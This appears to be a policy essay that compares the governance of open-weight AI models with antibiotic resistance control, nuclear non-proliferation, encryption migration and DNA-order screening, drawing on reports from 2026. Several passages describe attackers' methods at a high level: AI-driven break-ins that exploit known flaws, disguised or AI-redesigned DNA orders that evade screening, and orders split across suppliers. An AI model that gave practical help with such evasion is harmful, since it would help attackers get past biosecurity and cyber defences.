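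Better hygiene helped English hospitals reduce infections with MRSA, a strain of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists many antibiotics. In 2004 the government set a target of halving MRSA bloodstream infections. Hospitals improved handwashing, took more care with tubes inserted into veins, and tested patients for the bacterium on admission. Recorded cases fell from about 7,700 in 2003–04 to fewer than 3,000 in 2008–09. Because hospitals did all this at once, nobody can say how much each measure contributed.

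### Mixed evidence from farms

The EU's medicines and food safety agencies have reviewed ways to reduce the need for antibiotics on farms. Their report, *EMA and EFSA Joint Scientific Opinion on measures to reduce the need* (Murphy, Ricci and colleagues, 2017), divides prevention into three kinds. The first keeps disease off the farm, for example by controlling visitors and new animals. The second slows the spread of any disease that gets in, by housing different groups of animals separately. The third helps animals resist infection through vaccines, better feed and less stress.

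The agencies also looked for products that could replace antibiotics, such as probiotics and viruses that attack bacteria. Many papers discussed them, but few reported good tests on real farms. One substitute, zinc oxide, may favour resistant bacteria, and the EU stopped its medicinal use in pig feed in 2022. The agencies thought it reasonable to assume that lower antibiotic use would reduce resistance, but could not establish how much the alternatives would help.

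Farm biosecurity means measures that keep infections off a farm or stop them spreading within it. Dhaka, Chantziaras and colleagues (2023), in *Can Improved Farm Biosecurity Reduce the Need for Antimicrobials in Food Animals?*, found 27 studies of how biosecurity relates to antibiotic use. Fourteen linked better biosecurity to lower use, and five more linked better farm management to lower use, but another five found an uncertain or spurious connection. Nineteen of the 27 examined farms at a single point in time, so they can't show whether the better practices came before the lower use.

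The most encouraging results come from Belgium, where advisers helped farmers make changes and then measured what happened. On 61 pig farms, antibiotic use fell by 52 per cent in pigs between birth and slaughter and by 32 per cent in breeding animals. On 15 chicken farms it fell by 29 per cent. In another study, of 50 pig farms, the new measures cost a median of €3.96 per sow per year, while spending on antibiotics fell by a median of €7.68. These farmers were probably more willing to change than most, and antibiotic sales were falling across much of Europe at the time, so the advice may explain only part of the reductions.

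In one Danish study, however, herds that bought vaccines used more antibiotics, probably because farmers with sick pigs buy both. *Comparison of the antimicrobial consumption in weaning pigs in Danish sow herds* (Temtem, Kruse and colleagues, 2016) used VetStat records to compare 1,513 herds. Those that bought vaccines against two common pig diseases used 10.3 daily doses of antibiotics per 100 weaned pigs per day, compared with 6.6 for those that bought none of the three vaccines in the study. Vaccine purchases and herd size together explained only 7 per cent of the variation in antibiotic use.

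Norwegian salmon farms provide clearer evidence for vaccination. They used nearly 50 tonnes of antibiotics in 1987, mostly against a few bacterial diseases. After effective vaccines arrived in the early 1990s, use fell to a small fraction of that amount while production grew many times over. A vaccine against the main cause of prescriptions can greatly reduce antibiotic use. Pigs are a harder case because several infections with different causes can lead to the same prescription.

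### Why new antibiotics only buy time

Drug companies can also reduce the damage from resistance by developing new antibiotics that work against resistant bacteria. But any new antibiotic starts selecting for bacteria that resist it as soon as patients take it. American regulators approved linezolid, the first of a new class, in 2000, and doctors reported a resistant *S. aureus* infection the following year. Resistance may take years to become common, and many patients benefit in the meantime, but doctors will eventually need another drug.

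Doctors can keep a new antibiotic effective for longer by using it rarely, but its maker may then go bankrupt, as Achaogen did. Some governments therefore pay for access to an antibiotic instead of paying for each dose. In 2022 the National Health Service in England began paying up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, regardless of how many patients received them. A wider British scheme followed in 2024, with payments of £5 million to £20 million a year depending on a drug's value to the health service.

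Suppose a course of treatment costs £1,000 and 500 patients a year need it. Ordinary sales would bring in £500,000, and the company could earn more only by persuading doctors to prescribe the drug more often. With a fixed payment of £10 million, it earns the same from 500 patients as from 5,000, so it has no reason to encourage unnecessary use.

Fixed payments require officials to estimate what a drug is worth before they know how much resistance will spread, so they may overpay. A ten-year contract at £10 million a year totals £100 million, well below the cost of developing a typical new drug. So other countries need to contribute, but each would benefit from a new antibiotic even if it left the others to pay. The PASTEUR Act, a bill first introduced in the US Congress in 2020, would bring similar contracts to a much larger market.

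### When prevention works

Prevention works only when three conditions are met. Defence must be cheaper or faster than attack, or the defender will always be behind. Someone must pay for the defence, which is difficult when most of the benefit goes to other people. The defence must also reach the most exposed people, who are often the least able to help themselves.

| Hazard | Is defence cheaper or faster? | Who can pay? | Does it reach the most exposed? |
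|---|---|---|---|
| Infections caught in hospital | Yes, with good hygiene | Hospitals and governments | Often not, in poor countries |
| Hacking through known flaws | Yes, if owners install fixes promptly | Software makers and owners | In part |
| Weak encryption | Yes, once a replacement exists | Software makers and owners | Slowly, where equipment is old |
| An engineered epidemic | No, once it is spreading | Governments | Slowly |
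| Fake sexual images of real people | No | Nobody, because no defence is on sale | No |

None of these conditions depends on whether an attacker uses a closed or an open-weight model. Prevention therefore keeps working after a developer publishes a model's weights, unlike most account checks, bans and logs.

### AI-assisted hacking in autumn 2026

The best recent evidence on this point comes from *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 24 November 2026. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software that lets an AI model plan and carry out a break-in with little human help. Security firms originally built such tools to test their clients' defences.

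*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's finding that none of the weaknesses exploited was new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. AI had made attackers faster and more thorough and had cut their costs. They could now find in minutes a forgotten password or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks were easy to detect because the tools try so many things at once, though future versions may be stealthier.

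Attackers ran the tools on cheap open-weight models or on closed models they reached through illegal resellers. A company that had fixed its software was protected against both kinds of attack, whether or not an AI developer had checked its customers or kept its weights secret.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The hacker named the target and asked the AI to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes, the AI found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database through an ordinary input field. Programmers have known how to prevent this kind of flaw for more than twenty years.

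Many organisations lack these defences even though they are well known. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, points out that security professionals have recommended the same measures for years, if not decades, so more advice is unlikely to help much. Cost is a better explanation than a lack of advice, since an organisation pays for security now and may never see an attack. In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and called for urgent investment.

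The agency's finding that good practice prevents nearly everything may not hold for long, because it describes what criminals did that autumn, not what the strongest models can do. A week later, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, in which the testers had planted no flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours. If the models are closed and open-weight developers stay four to seven months behind, criminals could download a similarly capable model by the middle of 2027.

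### Why defenders move more slowly

AI helps defenders too. Witts (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that British officials were using advanced models to find flaws in government systems that would previously have taken weeks or months to discover. Software makers have also been fixing flaws faster. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update by November, and that the Linux kernel's developers had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

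After someone finds a flaw, somebody still has to confirm it, write a fix and distribute it, and then the owner of every affected machine has to install it. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what was wrong, then attack anyone who has not updated.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises an argument by Dave Chismon of the NCSC that automation suits attackers better than defenders. An attacking AI gets a clear signal because a break-in either works or fails, and most failures have no consequences. A defending AI has no equally clear sign of success, and it works on systems that people are using. An update can shut down a hospital's network as completely as an attack can, so someone has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it. Johnson notes that American policymakers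 were already dealing with outages that seemed to come partly from rushed updates.

Chismon's argument applies best to complicated organisations. A phone or home computer can usually update itself overnight, and the maker can test the update on a small group first. But Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* notes that some older equipment can't receive updates because its maker no longer supports it. The owner has to replace it, and a hospital may have to choose between buying a new scanner and hiring more nurses.

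### Early access for defenders

AI companies can give defenders a head start through early-access projects such as Glasswing and Daybreak. The benefit can spread beyond the partners, because one team that fixes a flaw in the Linux kernel protects millions of organisations that install the update.

How much a head start helps depends on how quickly server owners install the fix. Suppose a flaw affects a million servers, and each month owners fix half of those still vulnerable. After five months, about 31,000 remain vulnerable. If fixing half takes six months instead of one, about 560,000 remain vulnerable at that point.

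Fixing all but 31,000 servers would be an excellent defence against ordinary fraud or ransom attacks, since it removes about 97 per cent of the targets. It is less reassuring if any of the remaining servers controls a power grid. Companies could therefore give priority to makers of industrial and medical equipment, whose customers update slowly, as well as to large software firms, which would probably manage without help.

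Small organisations also need someone to act on what a model finds. Even free access to a strong model does little for a rural clinic that has nobody to do this. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) reported in December that some security firms could not keep up with the rise in attacks, though others disagreed.

One remedy is to move security work to software makers. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on connected products, will require makers to provide security updates, usually for at least five years. A clinic that buys new equipment after that will benefit without hiring an expert, but the law won't make its existing machines safer.

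### Weak encryption and the move to new standards

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they need a much larger repair than correcting one program. The companies had already told the US government. In their joint statement, they named no algorithms and withheld their methods (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026).

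Replacement encryption standards already exist. Governments have been preparing for years for quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption if engineers build large enough ones. The resulting "post-quantum" standards use different mathematics and do not share the new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had originally intended.

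British officials confirmed that the discovery was valid but saw no immediate threat. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. The agency kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the most important systems and stressed that it was not optional.

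Withholding a method of attack, unlike withholding a model, lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep selling models that are useful for everything else. The secrecy is meant to gain time for the migration, so it needs to last only until the vulnerable systems have changed. How long it will last is uncertain. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, which suggests that others could too, and the joint statement acknowledges that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

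Some organisations will probably miss the chance to switch to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA) to list every use of the older encryption and decide what to do about equipment that can't be updated. A security vendor told Otto that the switch would be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money or staff.

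New encryption also can't protect messages that someone has already copied. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now in the hope of reading it later. A stolen card number will have expired by then, but medical records and informants' names can stay sensitive for decades.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

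An AI model can describe how to make a virus more dangerous, but someone still has to produce the virus. One route is to order pieces of DNA from a company that makes them to order. The company then has a chance to stop misuse by comparing the order with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Like a software fix, this screening works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

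Many large DNA suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009 through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members account for about 80 per cent of the market by its own estimate. An attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so the remaining 20 per cent matters more than its size suggests.

Companies that screen DNA orders can also miss dangerous ones. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic, using simple tricks to disguise them. Of 38 suppliers, 36 sent the DNA. AI adds another way to disguise orders, by designing proteins that should do the same harm as a known toxin but have an unfamiliar sequence. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that screening software missed many such designs. They worked with the software's makers on an update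 that caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

An attacker who can try repeatedly has a fair chance of finding something in the remaining 3 per cent. But each order costs money, leaves a record and may lead the supplier to ask questions, while someone with an open-weight model can try thousands of prompts in private. Suppliers could make repeated attempts riskier by sharing information about suspicious orders. This could also make it harder for a customer to buy harmless-looking fragments from several companies and join them together.

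Screening adds little to the price of a DNA order, but companies that don't screen still avoid that cost. A law requiring every supplier to screen would remove their advantage. The Biden administration planned to require federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 the Trump administration ordered a revision of the policy. The law would also have to cover the makers of benchtop machines, which let laboratories produce short pieces of DNA themselves.

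### Harms that defence can't prevent

Once an engineered virus is spreading, defence is far slower than attack. Companies designed the first Covid-19 vaccines within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but testing them took most of the year, and many poor countries waited much longer for doses. Governments can prepare with measures that work against almost any airborne disease, such as stockpiling good masks and cleaning indoor air. Like farm biosecurity, these measures would also prevent some everyday infections, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came.

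Fraud with cloned voices is easier to contain because the money usually has to pass through a bank. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers tricked into paying criminals, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives both a reason to stop suspicious transfers. They can do this without knowing whether the voice on the phone was real or which model produced it.

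Fake sexual images have no equivalent defence. The person in the picture can't install anything to prevent someone from making one, and keeping every photograph offline is unrealistic. The Take It Down Act, an American law passed in 2025, requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This limits how far a picture spreads, but the victim has to find it first, and people may already have saved copies.

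## Cooperation between countries

A government can license, ban or tax a product only where its law applies. Resistant bacteria and copied AI models cross borders easily, so one country's rules may achieve little unless other countries adopt similar ones. Getting them to do so can be easier or harder, depending on how the countries' efforts combine.

### Three kinds of shared problem

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from its benefits and one person can enjoy them without leaving less for others. A world without smallpox is an example. Every country gains from such a good whether or not it helped pay for it, so each is tempted to free ride.

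Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that separate efforts can combine in different ways. The table shows the result if three countries make efforts of 5, 3 and 1.

| Kind of problem | What decides the result | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | The lowest effort | 1 | Eradicating polio |
| Sum of efforts | The total | 9 | Cutting greenhouse gases |
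| Single best effort | The highest effort | 5 | Deflecting an asteroid |

If the first country raises its effort from 5 to 6, the sum and the best effort both rise, but the weakest link stays at 1, so helping the third country would do more good.

Hirshleifer predicted that people would neglect weakest-link problems least, because nobody else can make up for a participant who does too little. When the outcome depends on the single best effort, everyone can hope that somebody else will act. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) and found the least free riding in weakest-link problems and the most in best-effort ones.

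Countries differ from one another more than participants in an experiment do, which can reverse that ranking. The economist Scott Barrett explains why in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Suppose a vaccine costs $1 billion to develop and would save one large country $3 billion. That country has reason to pay for it alone, as the United States did for polio vaccines. If the vaccine would instead save ten countries $200 million each, the total benefit is $2 billion, but no country will pay the $1 billion alone. Weakest-link problems become very hard if one country can't afford to take part or doesn't want to.

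The spread of nuclear weapons is closest to a weakest-link problem, in which the worst performer decides the outcome for everyone, since one new nuclear state can endanger countries that have kept their promises. The fit is imperfect because nine states already have the bomb and stopping a tenth is still worthwhile. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* instead treats the problem as many rivalries between pairs of states, which the superpowers could manage with threats and bribes.

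Resistance depends mainly on the total amount of antibiotics that all countries use. A country that uses less still keeps some of the benefit, because its own patients encounter fewer resistant bacteria. But a single gene can matter more than total use. Bacteria carrying the colistin-resistance gene reached Denmark, even though it had fed its pigs far less colistin than China had.

Discovering a new antibiotic takes a single best effort, since one successful laboratory can supply the world. This match is also loose, because a patent lets the maker exclude patients who can't pay, and the world needs a series of new drugs. *Planetary Antimicrobial Resistance Regimes and Collective Action* (Weldon, 2023) divides antimicrobial resistance into eight shared problems. Four are weakest-link problems, including access to drugs and the ability to detect resistance in every country. Two concern who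 will volunteer to pay for innovation, and only one is a tragedy of the commons. The last is getting countries to measure resistance in the same way, which would help them all but requires some to change their methods.

### What states gained by giving up the bomb

In 1963 the US Defense Department predicted that eight more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, for a total of twelve. Cost, lack of military need and moral pressure were among the reasons the department thought other countries might hold back (Knox and Squassoni, 2021). President Kennedy warned that year that 15 to 25 states might have a nuclear capability by the 1970s.

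The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent this and led negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material.

In return, these states keep the right to use nuclear energy peacefully and can get technical help with it. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass on their weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. Members also gain some assurance that other members aren't building nuclear weapons. This makes them safer, because a country that fears its neighbour is building a bomb may build its own.

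Most states never sought nuclear weapons, even when they could have built them. Carl Robichaud, who directs philanthropic funding on nuclear risks, argues in the magazine Asterisk that governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it. About a dozen countries, including Sweden, Canada and Australia, seriously considered or pursued the bomb from the 1950s onwards. The United States promised to defend allies that went without, and the Soviet Union restrained its own allies. Export controls made a weapons programme slower and more expensive, and governments that tried anyway risked sanctions or attack. Over time, many leaders also came to see the bomb as something a respectable country did not need.

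Historians disagree about how much of this restraint the treaty caused. Knox and Squassoni report that most observers think it played the pivotal role. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, because France, China and several states with active weapons programmes had not joined. The treaty now has 191 members, but that number is weak evidence either way, since a country that never wanted a bomb gives up little by signing.

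The years after India's 1974 test offer more persuasive evidence. The CIA thought ten more countries might follow, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did. By then, alliances, export controls and inspections were reinforcing the treaty, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

### The treaty after the 2026 review

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty normally hold a conference every five years to review it. The latest ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed statement, as did the previous two.

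Iran was the main obstacle to agreement at the 2026 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, objecting that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft to members. Russia had prevented agreement in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupies, and the United States had done so in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East.

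Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran blocked even a separate agreement on improving the review process. It suggests that the conference might have failed even without the dispute over Iran, because members were also quarrelling about Ukraine and North Korea.

The failure to reach consensus did not cancel any legal duties. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) quotes its disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the treaty's commitments remain. The next review is in 2031. But the five recognised nuclear powers have given other countries reason to doubt that they will keep their side of the bargain. The conference's final draft dropped criticism of states that were expanding or modernising their arsenals, and references to a replacement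 for New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* argues that governments increasingly treat the treaty's promises as separate obligations instead of parts of one exchange. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found that the same divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy remained in November.

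Countries with nuclear technology could offer it in exchange for restraint because others could not easily get it elsewhere. Such a bargain is harder to arrange for AI. The United States or China could offer poorer countries cheap access to a closed model if they agreed to common rules, but a country that can already download a nearly equivalent model has less reason to accept conditions.

### Voluntary plans for antibiotics

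No equivalent treaty limits antibiotic use. In September 2024, governments at the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration, which has no legal force. Besides the target for Access antibiotics, they aimed to cut annual deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10 per cent by 2030, from a 2019 baseline of 4.95 million. They also set a $100 million funding target to help countries carry out their national plans.

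The declaration was vaguer about farms. An early draft proposed cutting antimicrobial use in farming and food production by at least 30 per cent, but the final text says only that countries will strive to reduce it "meaningfully". The target for deaths is global, and no country has its own share to meet, so no particular government will have broken its word if the world misses it.

A new global action plan gives countries more detailed guidance. The Cattle Site's *WOAH adopts global antimicrobial resistance action plan for 2026-2036* reports that the 183 members of the World Organisation for Animal Health adopted the plan on 21 May 2026, and that WHO members did so two days later. Its six objectives cover awareness, surveillance, infection prevention, access to drugs, research, and coordination between government departments. In July, the UN's food and environment agencies had yet to approve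 it, and officials were still developing a way to measure progress.

The previous plan, from 2015, asked every country to write a national plan. By 2023, 178 countries had written one, but only about a tenth had set aside money to carry it out. Paying for laboratories and inspectors is harder than writing a plan, especially when part of the benefit goes to other countries.

Voluntary plans have advantages. Countries differ in how much disease they have, how many people lack antibiotics and how they raise animals, so a uniform limit would suit few of them. Governments are also more willing to join voluntary schemes, and can strengthen them later, as the nuclear suppliers did after 1974.

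Some researchers want a binding treaty on antibiotics. The legal scholars Steven Hoffman and Asha Behdinan argued for one in a 2016 article, and others have looked to the Paris climate agreement, under which each country chooses its own target but must report on its progress. Weldon's analysis suggests that such a treaty would have to combine limits on use with better access and new drugs. In a bargain much like the nuclear one, rich countries might therefore pay for medicines, laboratories and clean hospitals in poorer countries, which would agree to control sales and farm use.

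Countries can also create binding rules without a new treaty. WHO members can adopt regulations that bind every member except those that opt out. The International Health Regulations, which cover the reporting of disease outbreaks, took effect this way. But binding rules can be too narrow. Barrett notes that when China concealed the SARS outbreak in 2002 and 2003, the regulations required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report SARS. Governments have since widened the regulations.

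The bigger difficulty is deciding what to do about countries that stay out of a treaty or break it. Barrett argues that a punishment works only if it hurts the offender enough and the other members are willing to impose it. Two countries that share a polluted lake can each threaten to pollute again if the other does. But a hundred countries that had agreed to cut antibiotic use could not sensibly punish one offender by using more antibiotics themselves, because that would breed resistance at home, so they would need to withhold something other than their own restraint.

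Trade restrictions are the obvious candidate for getting countries to cooperate. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?*, explains that the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that refused to take part once enough others had joined. That made staying out expensive. Cheap substitutes for CFCs also made joining much easier, so trade restrictions alone might do less to secure cooperation on antibiotics.

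### The EU's rule on imported meat

The EU now uses trade to influence how farmers abroad use antibiotics. Two of the limits in its 2019 law on veterinary medicines also apply to imported animals and animal products. Farmers must not have given the animals antimicrobials to make them grow faster, or any that the EU reserves for people. The law applied inside the EU from January 2022, but the import rule had to wait for further legislation on certificates and approved countries, and took effect on 3 September 2026.

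An exporting country must be on an EU list, and an official vet there must certify that each consignment meets the rule. The certificate covers the animal's whole life. Border inspectors can test meat for traces of drugs, but these tests can miss months of antibiotic use if it ended long enough before slaughter. The EU therefore depends on the exporting country's records and vets, and on audits by EU officials.

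The import rule is narrower than the EU's domestic law because it omits the ban on routine preventive use. A foreign farmer can still give antibiotics to a whole healthy herd to prevent disease and sell the meat in Europe, provided the drugs aren't on the reserved list.

The rule also applies only to farms that supply the EU. An exporter can raise some animals without growth promoters for European customers and keep using growth promoters on the rest. The exporter may stop using them altogether if separating the two supply chains costs more, which is more likely where the EU buys a large share of the output. After only three months, it is too early to know how many farms have changed their practices.

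### One country's release supplies every other

Publishing an AI model is a best-effort problem in reverse, because the most capable published model determines the highest level of ability available to everyone. Suppose American, French and Chinese developers plan to publish models that score 60, 70 and 90 on some measure of dangerous ability. Users everywhere will be able to download the model that scores 90. The highest available score would stay at 90 if the United States banned its developers from publishing, but would fall to 70, the French model's score, if China alone held its model back.

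An agreement to keep the level below 50 would therefore need all three countries to join before publication, and any one of them could undo it. National limits could still reduce cumulative harm a little, but a release by one country could expose all the others to a catastrophe caused by a single user.

In late 2026, Chinese developers led in open-weight models, and AISI found one of their models comparable to a closed American model only months older. Western companies were trying to catch up. In late October the French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that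 Ergo scored 65 per cent on Amazon's own coding test, while the closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85 per cent. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

These releases reduce what other countries would gain if China stopped publishing models, because users could switch to other models. They also show why agreement is difficult. Hirshleifer's optimism about weakest links depends on everyone wanting the same result, but a government may see a popular open-weight model as a source of influence abroad, and the incentive to publish grows if a rival stops.

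*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that countries will find it harder to coordinate on AI than they did on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its argument is informal and concerns systems at or beyond human level, not the models people can download today. Coordinating on AI is easier than coordinating on antibiotics in one respect, because only a handful of countries train the strongest open-weight models, whereas nearly every country uses antibiotics. An agreement among those few governments could cover most of the problem for a while, but more countries will train such models as training becomes cheaper.

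Those governments share some interests. Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, warns that open-source AI is spreading to malicious groups outside any government's control and that policy has not kept pace. A criminal gang can use a Chinese model against a Chinese hospital as easily as against an American one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) favors international agreements over national rules, partly because deliberate attackers may live outside the country a model comes from. Another reason it gives is that checking compliance would require countries to cooperate, since no single country controls the whole supply of AI hardware.

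Governments could begin with work that gives no one much of an advantage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares this to how Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing for customers. It suggests cooperating on risk assessments, standards for managing risk, and ways to verify what developers are doing. Some of this research needs to succeed only once. If one country finds a reliable way to keep dangerous abilities out of a published model, all the others can use it, though they still have to persuade their developers to do so.

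### The Paris Call and the UN's deadline

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk.

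The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A small group can still usefully share alerts, because a warning about a new kind of attack helps whoever receives it. For limits on open-weight models, the absence of even these two countries matters a great deal, because Chinese developers and American companies that had not signed could publish their strongest models even if every signatory withheld its own.

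Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported the appeal in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so a successor will have to continue the effort.

A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty. Formal talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty began in 1965 and took three years, even though the two superpowers already agreed on the main aim. Robichaud points out that it then took decades, and shocks such as India's nuclear test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, to produce strong inspections. At the lag AISI has measured, a year is long enough for open-weight models to match closed models that nobody has yet released. A framework that took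 three years to negotiate would need rules that officials could update without renegotiating it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, could advise on such updates. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends that the panel guide and coordinate, particularly in explaining AI science to the public. Shared evidence would help countries resolve disagreements about how dangerous a model is. It would help less when a country accepts the danger and prefers to publish the model anyway, which a scientific panel has no power to prevent.

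### Could market access work for AI models?

The EU is a large market for AI as well as for meat, and it could refuse entry to models that fail its safety rules, as it already does in part. The AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Open-weight models are exempt from some of its duties unless they pose a systemic risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

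Market access gives governments influence over a producer only if the producer wants the customers and officials can keep out products that break the rules.

| Product | Does the producer need European customers? | Can the EU keep it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Imported beef | Often | Yes, at ports and border posts |
| Closed model sold from abroad | Often | Largely, by acting against the seller and its partners |
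| Open-weight model run by a hosting company | Sometimes | In part, by acting against the host |
| Weights that a user downloads | Seldom, if the developer earns nothing from them | No |

A closed model fits fairly well. Its operator needs paying customers and can block European accounts if regulators require it, as Anthropic blocked all users after the American directive in June. Determined users can disguise their location, but a bank or hospital is unlikely to build its systems on a service it can't legally buy.

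Downloaded weights are different because they don't pass through customs. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data in January 2025, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. People in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face and run them on their own computers. This didn't undermine the order, which concerned privacy, because running a model privately avoids sending data to China. But under a similar order against a model that helped people make weapons, people could still download the model and use it for that purpose.

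A developer can also withdraw from a market without preventing people there from using its model. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, did not give people and companies based in the EU the right to use the models directly. Criminals would have no reason to obey this restriction, although careful companies would.

In one respect, market access could work better for models than for meat. A farmer can keep a separate herd for Europe, but training a large model twice is very expensive. If the EU required developers to filter dangerous biology out of the training data, a company that wanted European business would probably train one filtered model and publish it everywhere. A rule that required only refusals added after training would have much less effect abroad, because the developer could cheaply add them to a European version and publish a version without them elsewhere.

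This gives the EU some influence over developers that publish weights to attract paying customers, including Chinese companies that also sell access through their own servers. The EU could make permission to sell that access depend on how the company tests and releases its open-weight models. It would have to decide before the weights are published, and it would need the developer's cooperation to check the training data, much as it relies on foreign vets to certify meat. A developer with few European customers, or with a government willing to cover its losses, could publish anyway and give up the sales.
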